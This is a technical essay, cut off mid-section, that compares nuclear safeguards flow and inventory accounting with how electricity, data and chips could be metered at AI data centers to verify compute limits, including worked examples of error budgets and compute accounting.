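# Metering points at data center boundaries as counterparts of flow measurement points in nuclear safeguards

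## How nuclear safeguards measure flow, and how an AI data center is laid out

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries keep their civilian uranium and plutonium out of nuclear weapons. They rely mainly on bookkeeping. A nuclear plant's operator measures the material that comes in, goes out and remains on hand, and the country's government passes the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors examine the records, repeat some of the measurements and test whether the accounts balance.

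Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence, a government that promises to limit its AI computing, or to use a site only for declared purposes, would similarly have to convince others that it keeps the promise. Most large AI computation takes place in data centers, buildings that house thousands of computers together with their power supply and cooling. Electricity and data enter such a building through a limited number of cables, and meters on those cables might serve the same purpose as scales and sampling stations in a nuclear plant. The operator runs the data center and declares what it does, and the verifier is an outside party that checks the declaration without relying on the operator's word.

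### Balance areas and measurement points

Nuclear accounting begins with a boundary around a plant or part of it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as one where the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out can be determined, and where the physical inventory can be determined when necessary, by specified procedures. Both quantities are needed to draw up a balance. Most facilities form a single area, but large plants that manufacture or reprocess fuel often need several, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008).

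When material crosses the boundary of the area, the government has to report it as an inventory change. It does not have to report movements within the area, though a few events there, such as the transformation of one element into another in a reactor, also count as inventory changes. An operator can therefore run the plant day to day without notifying the IAEA of each step.

The boundary of a material balance area depends partly on measurement quality, because the IAEA relates the size of an area to how accurately its material can be balanced. It also depends on walls, seals and cameras, which help ensure that no material bypasses the measurement points. A state may ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that the accounts for that step rest on what goes in and what comes out. This provision may be the most attractive feature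 of the nuclear system for AI companies, which guard their models and code closely.

The IAEA defines a key measurement point as a place where nuclear material is in a form that can be measured to determine how much is moving or in stock. Flow points are places that material passes through, such as a receiving dock or a transfer line between two areas, and inventory points are places where it is at rest, such as a storage vault. Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Considerations for Coated Particle Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2022) describes a model uranium fuel plant with four balance areas, nine flow points and four inventory points.

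The reports also separate flow from inventory. Each inventory change report names the flow point the material passed, and each inventory listing shows what was at every inventory point on the day of the count. The IAEA and the state agree on all these points beforehand in a document called a facility attachment.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) describes a plant with three areas in a row: one for incoming uranium, one for the process that turns it into fuel, and one for finished products. The plant has six measurement points. Feed material passes the first when it arrives, the second on its way into the process, and the third on its way out, then leaves the site as fuel assemblies at the fourth. The fifth is for receipts and shipments of high-grade material, and the sixth is for solid waste and laboratory samples.

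Splitting a plant in this way has a statistical purpose. Large stocks of feed and finished fuel sit in containers or assemblies that inspectors can count. If those stocks shared an area with the process, they would obscure the small discrepancies that matter. The accounting handbook explains that keeping the stocks in separate areas makes the balance for the process a more sensitive indicator.

Transfers between sites allow another check, because the shipper and the receiver both measure the same material. If the shipper declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the books show a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg, which someone has to explain.

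### Closing the balance

At intervals, usually once a year in a fuel fabrication plant, the operator counts and measures everything in the area. This physical inventory is then compared with the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there according to the records. The book inventory is the previous physical inventory plus all increases since then, minus all decreases. The gap between book and physical inventory is the material unaccounted for:

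material unaccounted for = beginning inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory

A positive result means that the operator found less than the records imply, and a negative result means that the operator found more.

What counts as a normal result depends on the form of the material. A power reactor holds uranium in sealed fuel assemblies with serial numbers, so accounting for it means counting the assemblies, and the material unaccounted for should be zero. Any other result points to a mistake in the records or to missing material. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects a nonzero figure, because every scale, sample and laboratory analysis has some error. Some material also sticks to the inside of pipes, filters and ducts, where it can't be weighed directly, and some goes into scrap and waste of uncertain composition. According to the accounting handbook,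 material unaccounted for therefore does not by itself indicate diversion, though it does provide an estimate of the quantity that might have been available for diversion.

An example with invented figures shows how to judge such a result. A plant begins the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. The book inventory is then 1,100 kg, but the year-end count is 1,088 kg, so 12 kg are unaccounted for. Suppose each of the four measured totals has a standard error of 0.2 percent. A standard error is the typical size of the chance deviation between a measured value and the true one.

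| Term | Measured (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Increases | 4,000 | 8.0 |
| Decreases | 3,900 | 7.8 |
| Ending inventory | 1,088 | 2.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | 12 | 11.6 |

The last standard error is smaller than the sum of the other four because independent errors partly cancel. It equals the square root of the sum of their squares: √(2.0² + 8.0² + 7.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 11.6 kg. Its symbol in safeguards texts is σ<sub>MUF</sub>, where MUF stands for material unaccounted for.

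The missing 12 kg are about one standard error, which is unremarkable. Inspectors usually set the alarm at two or three standard errors, here 23 or 35 kg. With limits of two standard errors, measurement error alone puts about 5 percent of balances above or below the limits. Using three makes false alarms much rarer, but larger losses can then go undetected.

A balance below the limit does not prove that nothing was removed. If someone had removed 12 kg, the balance would exceed the 23 kg limit only about one time in six. A theft would have to reach about 42 kg, roughly 1 percent of the plant's receipts, to have a 95 percent chance of being detected. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual, lists four quantities that characterize any such test, any three of which determine the fourth: the size of the loss,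 the time over which it occurs, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm.

The example also shows that the two flow measurements deserve the most care. They account for more than nine tenths of the squared error because four times as much material passed through the plant as it held at the start. The IAEA notes that in many fuel fabrication plants, the flows over a balance period exceed the amount in process. The quality of the balance then depends mainly on the instruments at the boundary.

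### Errors that do not average out

The arithmetic above treats errors as independent, but the errors of real instruments are not fully independent. The glossary distinguishes random error, which varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when measurements are averaged, from systematic error, which stays the same over a series of measurements. If a scale reads slightly high every day, averaging more weighings will not remove the error. Only calibration against a known standard reveals the bias, and some unknown bias remains even afterwards.

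Pillay compares random and shared errors using the example of a uranium conversion plant that takes in one tonne a day for 60 days. Each daily measurement has a random error of 0.05 percent, and all of them share a further error of 0.05 percent. Over the 60 days, the random error grows to only about 4 kg, while the shared error grows to 30 kg, almost eight times as much.

The same case also shows how much a minor stream can add to the total error. The plant's input and products each have an error of about 30 kg, and the two inventories have 40 kg each. The waste amounts to only 0.72 tonnes, little more than 1 percent of the input, but it contributes 76 kg of error because the plant measures it badly. The combined standard error is about 104 kg, or 0.17 percent of throughput, and the waste accounts for more than half of the variance. Better scales on the main input line would therefore reduce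 the combined error very little.

The IAEA publishes the relative uncertainties it expects when operators close a material balance for a whole plant. These are 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.8 percent for uranium reprocessing, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 percent for scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience. They are good by industrial standards, but 1 percent of a 5,000 kg flow of plutonium is still 50 kg, enough for several weapons.

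A thief with access to the books can exploit this. One method, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), is to remove material, record the smaller inventory truthfully and let the loss pass as measurement error. It works best where the uncertainty is large because instruments are poor or throughput is high. The thief may also inflate entries such as discarded waste to produce the desired final figure. Another method is to remove material but leave the old figures in the records. The balance then looks perfect, and only an inspector who measures the containers independently will notice the loss.

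Shorter periods and smaller areas help with some of these problems. Near-real-time accountancy uses frequent estimates of the material in process to close balances between the annual counts. It can reveal a loss sooner and, if the plant is divided into smaller units, show roughly where the loss occurred. Many small thefts over a long time are still difficult to detect, and finding them requires tests that combine the results of successive periods.

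### Why the method works for nuclear material

Pillay derives the balance equation from the conservation of mass, which means that whatever entered an area and did not leave must still be inside. Reactors consume uranium and produce plutonium, and plutonium decays in storage, so operators calculate these changes and enter them in the accounts as losses and production. Apart from these known processes, uranium does not appear or disappear, and nobody can copy it.

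The material also has to pass through a small number of known places. If even one opening is unmeasured, material could leave through it without appearing in the balance, however accurate the instruments at the other openings are. Inspectors therefore verify a plant's design during construction and later, and they supplement measurement with cameras and with seals that show whether somebody has opened a container.

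Finally, everyone uses the same units, which the IAEA prescribes: grams of plutonium, grams of enriched uranium together with the grams of fissile isotopes it contains, and kilograms of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Laboratories in different countries can calibrate against common reference materials and get the same result for the same sample. Plutonium measurements taken at the entrance can be compared with those taken at the exit.

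### The path of electricity through a data center

An AI data center differs from an ordinary one mainly in its chips. It uses accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, in whatever number format the chip is using. Manufacturers state a chip's peak rate in operations per second, which is usually higher for less precise formats. Utilization is the share of that peak rate the chip achieves. It is well below 100 percent in most real work because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

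Electricity reaches these chips in stages. A large site draws high-voltage power from the grid through a utility feed, where the supplier normally has its billing meter. Transformers lower the voltage, first for distribution around the site and then for use inside the buildings. The backup supply comes next, with batteries that carry the load for the first seconds or minutes of an outage until generators take over. Power distribution units then divide the supply among racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Many of these units have their own meters. Within the rack or server, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators next to each accelerator lower the voltage to the one volt or so that the chip needs.

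Some operators put the batteries in the racks, and some sites generate part of their own power, but in every design the current branches before it reaches the accelerators. Pumps, fans and chillers draw some of the power before it reaches the racks, and ordinary processors, memory and network equipment inside the servers draw some of the rest. A meter at the utility feed therefore measures everything the grid supplies to the site, but it can't separate the accelerators from the other equipment. Measuring the accelerators alone requires meters close to the chips, and a large site would need a great many of them.

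### The path of data

Data enters and leaves through optical fibers that connect the site to the internet, the operator's other sites, or both. Routers at the edge pass the traffic to the building network, which links servers with storage systems, management computers and outside users. A site with several halls also has inter-hall links, which are bundles of fiber that carry traffic between halls.

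A separate, much faster network usually connects the accelerators to one another. Its fastest links are the shortest ones, which join accelerators in the same server or rack over copper or circuit boards. Slower links, often optical, run through switches to other racks, and to other halls when a single job spans several. Accelerators can exchange many times more data with each other than crosses the outside fiber, and most of that data never leaves the building.

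The traffic on each part of the network depends on the work the accelerators are doing. Training produces an AI model. Accelerators repeatedly run the model on large amounts of data, compare its output with the desired result and slightly adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters. A big training run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and they have to exchange results at nearly every step so that they all continue from the same parameters. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. One request needs far fewer accelerators, often just those in a single server or rack, and separate groups of accelerators can serve different users without exchanging data.

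Training and inference can also mix. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model first produces many answers, which is inference, and its parameters are then adjusted according to how good the answers were. A site may also train a model in one hall and serve customers from another.

### A reference facility

An invented reference facility makes the quantities easier to compare. It has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. These chips resemble Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and newer accelerators are faster and draw more power.

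At full load, each accelerator chip draws about 700 watts. Its share of the server's other components, including processors, memory, network equipment and fans, adds about 570 watts, counting conversion losses. Cooling and losses between the utility feed and the rack add about 130 watts more. The total is 1.4 kW per accelerator, so a site with 100,000 accelerators draws 140 MW at the feed. About half of the electricity the site buys reaches the chips whose work a verifier wants to know about.

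The combined peak rate is 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, which is plausible for a well-run training job, the site would execute 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29 days, during which the site would use roughly 97,000 MWh at a constant load of 140 MW.

Small percentages matter here, as they do in a uranium plant. One percent of the power at the feed is 1.4 MW, enough to run 1,000 of these accelerators and their share of servers and cooling.

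## What enters and leaves a data center, and what can be balanced

Electricity, data and chips cross the boundary of a data center, and a verifier can measure them there. Computation does not cross the boundary, and an accelerator executes an operation within a few billionths of a second and usually overwrites the result soon afterward, so no stock of operations builds up for an inspector to count at the end of the year.

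The balance equation for nuclear material therefore cannot be used to account for computing operations. If a verifier filled it in for the reference facility, the beginning inventory, increases, decreases and ending inventory would all be zero, whether the accelerators had trained a large model or stood idle. The verifier instead has to estimate how much computation would be possible given what does cross the boundary.

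### Electricity and heat

Energy does balance. Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, apart from a little that batteries hold for a while. Over any period:

electricity supplied = heat removed + increase in stored energy

At full load, the reference facility draws 140 MW and must remove 140 MW of heat. The two would balance whether the accelerators were training a declared model, training a secret one or multiplying random numbers. The number of operations can't be calculated from this balance either, because the energy used per operation varies with the chip and the work.

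An energy balance can, however, help to find a power supply that bypasses the feed meter, which measures electricity where it enters the site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggest inspecting sites for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the metered power with the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. If the feed meter showed 140 MW while the cooling system removed 154 MW, the other 14 MW would have to come from a source the feed meter doesn't measure. That is enough power for 10,000 accelerators with their share of servers and cooling.

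Such a comparison can be no more accurate than the heat measurement, and heat leaves a building in several ways. Water consumption is a poor substitute for measuring heat because it depends on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling uses 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour on average, according to figures that Baker and colleagues quote, but a site with chillers may need almost none. At the reference facility, evaporative cooling would use roughly 250,000 to 400,000 liters an hour.

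### Data

A verifier can measure data with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link without taking part in the communication. Counting the bytes is easy, but the amounts entering and leaving don't have to balance, because the operator can copy, compress or delete files, and the accelerators can generate terabytes of new data from a short command. If 10 terabytes enter a site and 2 leave, the difference does not show how much data is inside.

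The volume of data also has little connection with the amount of computation. One copy of a training dataset can serve any number of training runs. A finished model's parameter file is the same size whether the training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>26</sup>. Traffic can still give clues about the kind of work in progress, but through its pattern rather than a balance of what enters and leaves.

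Data can also bypass the measurement point more easily than electricity can. A person could carry a dataset or a model out of the building on a few storage drives. Baker and colleagues compare AI's inputs by physical size and by how specific they are to large-scale AI. Datasets and algorithms are physically small, while chips and electricity supplies are relatively large. Of these, only high-end AI chips are both large and specialized, because electricity has many other uses.

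### Chips

Accelerators are much like sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can account for by counting. At an item facility, the IAEA's term for a plant that holds all its material in such units, inspectors also check the identity of each unit and confirm that nobody has altered it.

The same procedure would work for chips. Suppose the reference facility starts a month with 100,000 accelerators, receives 1,500 replacements and sends 1,400 faulty ones back to the manufacturer. The register should then list 100,100, and counting the accelerators in the racks and the spare-parts store should give exactly that number. A count has no measurement error, so even one missing accelerator needs an explanation.

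A serial number does not prove how fast a chip is, and a manufacturer might help an operator understate the chip's speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on chips, because a physical asset is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

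A confirmed inventory of accelerators sets an upper limit on computation. At their combined peak rate, the reference facility's accelerators would execute about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. The inventory does not show how the operator used this capacity. The operator can use an accelerator for prohibited work without removing it from its rack, whereas diverting a fuel assembly requires removing it or tampering with it.

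### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting as a substitute for the missing balance. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did, then checks whether declared work accounts for a high share of it. Earlier authors used the term for the estimate alone. Baker and colleagues also include the comparison between the sources of computation and its uses, which would ideally match completely.

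The purpose of the check is to rule out large undeclared uses of declared clusters, which are groups of connected AI chips. A use is large if it occupies thousands of chips for several months. The check doesn't cover secret data centers, so a verifier has to look for them by other means. The verifier also needs evidence that the declared work took place. One source is re-execution, which means running a sample of the work again to check that it gives the recorded result.

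The main difficulty is that no simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

**Counting chip-hours.** A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, and cloud companies already bill customers by this unit. Meters on the power distribution units could show when servers are active, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal attempts to get around the meters. The verifier then assumes that the operator worked efficiently and converts the declared operations into chip-hours:

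chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose the reference facility declares a single training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which took all its accelerators 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. Each accelerator has a peak rate of 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per hour. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the run accounts for only 56 million chip-hours. A fifth of the total is unaccounted for, even though the operator made an honest declaration, because the job ran at 40 percent utilization.

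If the verifier assumes 40 percent instead, the account balances, but an operator has more room to cheat. An operator who secretly reaches 50 percent can finish the declared run in 56 million chip-hours and use the other 14 million for something else. That is enough for 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the declared run. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming the best utilization operators can achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

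Better meters would hardly reduce the uncertainty in this example, because the chip-hours are already well known and the gap comes from the assumed utilization. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can reduce the uncertainty of its balance by buying better scales.

The verifier can also estimate operations from physical measurements, such as the chips' power draw, and compare the estimate with the declared total. Repeated work complicates this comparison. During training, accelerators often recalculate intermediate results because fetching them from memory would be less efficient. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model operations, which count each unique step once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats.

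In a training step, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so if the accelerators repeat the entire forward pass, the total rises from three units of work to four. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> model operations then takes 1.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> hardware operations, and a verifier who credits only the model operations finds a quarter of the work unexplained. An agreement could limit the ratio of hardware to model operations, but banning repeats would make training much less efficient. The method is easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no such repeats.

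Each declared job should produce a recognizable pattern, or physical signature, in power draw or data traffic. The verifier counts the chip-hours that show the expected pattern and treats them as explained by the job. An operator might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for research into whether this would work.

With any of these methods, an operator can cheat by inflating the declared work, much as a nuclear operator might overstate discarded waste to cover a loss. The operator could declare the same job twice, submit code containing calculations that the accelerators never ran, or declare inference whose answers it could have obtained with less computation. Checks for duplicates address the repeated job. Baker and colleagues consider the calculations that never ran the hardest to counter.

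### Plutonium production in research reactors

Nuclear safeguards have faced a similar problem with reactors, which make plutonium from the uranium inside them. No one can weigh this plutonium on arrival because it doesn't come in from outside, so operators calculate the amount, partly from the total heat the reactor has generated.

The splitting of uranium atoms that heats a reactor also releases neutrons, and plutonium forms when uranium-238 captures some of them. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, explain that monitoring a reactor's power therefore gives an upper bound on its plutonium production. According to Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, in *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), a research reactor below about 25 MW of thermal power cannot produce 8 kg of plutonium in a year. The IAEA calls this amount a significant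 quantity and uses it as a measure of weapons potential. Producing 8 kg in a year at 25 MW corresponds to just under 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes an instrument for this purpose, the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor. It measures the flow and temperature of the water in the reactor's primary cooling loop and calculates the heat the water carries away:

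thermal power = mass flow × specific heat of water × temperature rise

Water that flows at 240 kg per second and warms by 10°C removes about 10 MW of heat. Inspectors add up the readings over time to get the total energy, then use it to judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium. The sensors belong to the IAEA, so the result does not depend on the operator's instruments. The same method could measure the heat leaving a liquid-cooled data center.

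*A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, by Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, describes another design, a portable monitor that counts the neutrons leaking through a reactor's shielding. The neutron count is proportional to thermal power, so inspectors can compare later readings with those taken when they had confirmed the power level.

A data center verifier could use energy readings in much the same way, to confirm a declared operating history and set an upper bound on what the site might have produced in secret. The readings are most conclusive when close to zero, because accelerators cannot compute without power. Similarly, the IAEA can use power monitoring to confirm that a reactor is shut down or has not run long enough to make a significant quantity of plutonium.

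Research reactors and data centers can also both be misused at normal power. Research reactors have many positions where scientists expose samples to neutrons, and inspectors often cannot seal these positions because they are in frequent use. An operator could put undeclared uranium in one while keeping the power at the declared level. A data center operator could similarly replace declared work with secret work. Irregular schedules make deviations harder to spot, as Reid and colleagues point out for research reactors.

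The link between energy and output is much closer in a reactor than in a data center, however. Each fission releases roughly the same amount of energy and only two or three neutrons, which limits the plutonium per megawatt-day, though the amount also depends on the fuel and operating schedule. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* gives a maximum of 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year with very rapid refueling, and a more realistic maximum of 15 kg given the outages seen so far. In a data center, no physical constant links computing operations to electricity so closely, and each new generation of chips changes the ratio.

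Plutonium production also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can look for traces of plutonium in hot cells, the shielded rooms where an operator would extract it from irradiated uranium. Neutrons also alter impurities in the reactor's structure, so analysts can work out the reactor's cumulative power history from small samples of the vessel. An accelerator chip has no comparable physical record of the operations it has executed.

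### Separative work in enrichment plants

Uranium enrichment involves a quantity that resembles computation in another way. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium weapons depend on. Centrifuges divide this feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a residue, called tails, with less. Separative work measures how much separation the centrifuges achieved:

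W = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The result is in separative work units.

Separative work, like computing operations, is performed by machines and cannot be stored or shipped on its own. A plant's capacity is the number of centrifuges times the work each can do in a year, just as a data center's capacity is the number of accelerators times their peak rate. The same capacity can serve very different purposes. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 percent in the tails, about 5,300 separative work units yield a tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent. They could instead yield about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains almost the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant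 quantity.

Measuring what enters and leaves can show how much work an enrichment plant did, but not how much a data center did. An enrichment plant's operator weighs the uranium that enters and leaves and measures its enrichment, and a formula converts those measurements into separative work. IAEA load cells can weigh the cylinders to better than 0.1 percent. If a plant could perform 10,000 separative work units a year and its declared uranium accounts for 6,000, the other 4,000 were idle capacity or work on undeclared uranium. Compute accounting also compares capacity with declared work, but no formula converts the files that entered and left a data center into the number of operations performed, so the verifier has to examine the declared job itself.

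Inspectors at enrichment plants also check what kind of product the centrifuges are making. The IAEA guide describes a continuous enrichment monitor, which combines measurements of gamma radiation from uranium-235 in the product pipes with measurements of the gas pressure. The monitor reports only whether the uranium is still low-enriched and sends an alarm if it cannot confirm this. The nearest equivalent in a data center would be a detector that distinguishes training from inference without measuring the amount of either.

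### Nuclear measurements and their counterparts

| Nuclear flow measurement | Data center counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | Site or hall with known entrances for power, data and chips | Well, if nothing bypasses the entrances |
| Flow measurement point | Feed meter, network tap, or dock where chips arrive | Partly; none measures a flow of operations |
| Inventory measurement point | Racks and spare-parts store | Well for chips |
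| Book inventory | Register of chips | Well for chips |
| Physical inventory of material in process | None for operations | No match |
| Shipper/receiver difference | Chips shipped by the manufacturer compared with chips received | Well |
| Plutonium production calculated from thermal power | Largest computation that the energy and chips allow | Loosely; the energy cost of an operation varies widely |
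| Separative work calculated from uranium flows | None; data flows do not determine operations | No match |
| Material unaccounted for | Chip-hours or operations that declared work does not explain | Loosely; the result depends on assumed utilization |

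## Electricity meters from the utility feed to the rack

An energy reading can put an upper bound on a site's computation only if it covers all the electricity that reached the accelerators. Utilities and operators already have meters at several points between the grid and the racks, mostly for billing and running the building. Meters near the grid are usually more accurate than those at the racks.

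### How a meter measures energy

The voltage and current on a high-voltage line are far too high for a meter, so instrument transformers first scale both down. If a single 138,000-volt line brings all 140 MW to the reference facility, each of its three conductors carries about 590 amperes at about 80,000 volts to ground. A voltage transformer with a ratio of 1,200 to 1 reduces the voltage to about 66 volts at the meter, and a current transformer with a ratio of 160 to 1 reduces the current to about 3.7 amperes.

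The meter samples these small voltages and currents many times in each cycle of the alternating current. It multiplies each voltage by the current at the same instant and adds up the products:

energy = k<sub>V</sub> × k<sub>I</sub> × Σ (v<sub>1</sub>i<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>i<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>i<sub>3</sub>) Δt

Here v and i are the scaled-down voltage and current of each conductor, Δt is the time between samples, and k<sub>V</sub> and k<sub>I</sub> are the two transformer ratios. In the example, the ratios multiply to 192,000, so the meter handles only about 730 watts. If a technician enters a current ratio of 150 instead of 160, every reading will be about 6 percent too low, and the record will omit almost 9 MW. A verifier therefore has to check the transformers and the settings as well as the meter.

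The international standard IEC 62053-22 sets accuracy classes for meters of this kind. Class 0.2S limits the error to 0.2 percent for currents from 5 percent of the rated current up to the maximum, when voltage and current are in phase. The limit is 0.4 percent between 1 and 5 percent of the rated current. The North American standard, ANSI C12.20, has a class 0.2 with the same basic limit, and both standards also define a stricter 0.1 percent class.

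At 140 MW, a meter error of 0.2 percent is 0.28 MW, as much power as 200 accelerators use with their share of servers and cooling. Good voltage and current transformers can each add an error of as much as 0.2 percent. Three independent errors of this size combine to about 0.35 percent, which is 0.5 MW or 350 accelerators. Most of this error is systematic, because the same instruments stay in place for years.

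### Billing totals and fast readings

A billing meter adds up energy over fixed intervals, often 15 minutes long. At full load, the reference facility uses 35 MWh in that time. It would use the same amount if its power swung between 130 and 150 MW every few seconds, so the total does not show how the load varied within the interval.

Billing is even slower. Some sites promise grid operators that they will cut their load when power is short. According to Garanin, an energy executive, a site's own monitors may show at once that it broke this promise, but the grid operator often works out the financial consequences only in the monthly settlement.

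Fault recorders, which capture grid disturbances such as lightning strikes on a line, sample much faster. *PRC-002-3*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires at least 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. But these recorders save only short periods around a disturbance, and only when a trigger starts them. ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, reported multiple cases in which companies had no data because of inadequate trigger settings.

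Interval totals are enough to estimate how much computing a site could have done, but recognizing training from the pattern of its power use requires continuous readings at far shorter intervals than billing meters normally store.

### Metering points on the way to the racks

The number of meters rises quickly along the supply path. The estimates below assume 2.5 MW generators, backup supply units of 1 to 2 MW, and racks with 32 accelerators and two power inputs each.

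| Metering point | What the reading includes | What it leaves out | Meters at the reference facility | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | Everything the grid supplies | On-site generation and energy from batteries | 1 to 4 | Utility |
| On-site generators and batteries | Energy each unit delivers, and what batteries take in | Grid power that goes straight to the load | 60 or more | Operator |
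| Backup supply output | Racks, and any pumps or controls on the same supply | Most cooling, and losses in the backup supply | About 100 | Operator |
| Power distribution units | The racks connected to each unit | Cooling, and losses further upstream | Several hundred | Operator or landlord |
| Rack inputs | Servers, storage and network equipment | Building equipment | About 6,250 | Operator or tenant |

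The main transformer between the grid and the site may lose about half a percent of the power, or 0.7 MW at the reference facility. The reading at the utility feed includes this loss only if the meter is on the transformer's high-voltage side.

The next useful metering point is the output of the backup supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses inside this supply at 2 to 4 percent. A meter on the output excludes these losses and usually the chillers, because most operators don't run chillers from the backup supply. They often connect pumps, fans and control systems that have to keep working during an outage, so the reading may still include some cooling load.

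Meters in power distribution units give finer readings, by row or by circuit. In a colocation data center, a landlord rents space to several companies and may also use these meters to bill them. Landlords often know little about power use at the level of racks or servers, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). A verifier there might need the cooperation of both the landlord and the tenants.

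A meter at the rack input excludes the energy used by the building's equipment, but some of the energy it measures never reaches an accelerator. Mughees and colleagues estimate that the rack's power supplies lose 4 to 6 percent of the energy passing through them, and that the voltage regulators next to the chips lose another 8 to 12 percent. The servers' other components also use some.

Manufacturers of metered distribution units typically state an error of about 1 percent for models intended for billing and up to 5 percent for simpler ones. The effect on the total depends on whether the errors are independent. If each of the 6,250 rack meters has its own random error of 1 percent, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.016 MW, about what a dozen accelerators draw. If all the meters come from one factory and read 1 percent low, the total is off by 1.27 MW, enough to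 power 900. Comparing a random sample of the installed meters with a calibrated instrument would reveal most of a shared error.

Newer equipment needs fewer meters because each rack draws more power. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system holds 72 accelerators and consumes 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues, so about 600 such racks would use as much power as the reference facility's 3,125 racks. Some new designs distribute direct current to the racks. The accuracy classes of IEC 62053-22 apply only to alternating current, and the corresponding standard for direct current, IEC 62053-41, has looser classes of 0.5 and 1 percent.

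### Power usage effectiveness

Data center operators commonly describe their overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It compares the energy the whole facility uses with the energy that goes to its information technology (IT) equipment, meaning servers, storage and network devices:

PUE = total facility energy ÷ energy used by IT equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to IT equipment. The overhead, as a share of the total, is 1 − 1/PUE. The reference facility draws 140 MW at the feed and 127 MW at the racks, which gives a PUE of 1.10 and an overhead of 13 MW, or 9.3 percent.

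ISO/IEC 30134-2 defines PUE over a full year and allows three places for measuring IT energy. Category 1 measures it at the output of the backup supply, category 2 at the output of the power distribution units, and category 3 at the input of the IT equipment. Suppose cables and distribution units at the reference facility lose 1.4 MW between the backup supply and the racks. A category 1 measurement then gives an IT load of 128.4 MW and a PUE of 1.09, while category 3 gives 127 MW and 1.10. The PUE values differ by only 0.01, but the 1.4 MW difference in measured load is enough to power 1,000 accelerators.

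A verifier also can't replace the rack meters with a typical PUE. Mughees and colleagues assume a range of 1.1 to 1.2, which means overhead takes 9.1 to 16.7 percent of the feed. With a 140 MW feed, the IT load could be between 117 and 127 MW. An operator who claimed a PUE of 1.2 but achieved 1.1 could use the difference to power more than 8,000 undeclared accelerators and their servers.

An honestly reported annual figure can also mislead a verifier who applies it to a shorter period. Chillers use more power in summer, and some overhead continues when the servers are idle, so the ratio during a 29-day training run could differ considerably from the yearly average.

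### The energy balance of the reference facility

With meters at both ends of the path, the verifier can test whether the electricity that entered the site matches what its equipment used:

feed + on-site generation = rack inputs + cooling and other building loads + conversion losses + increase in stored energy

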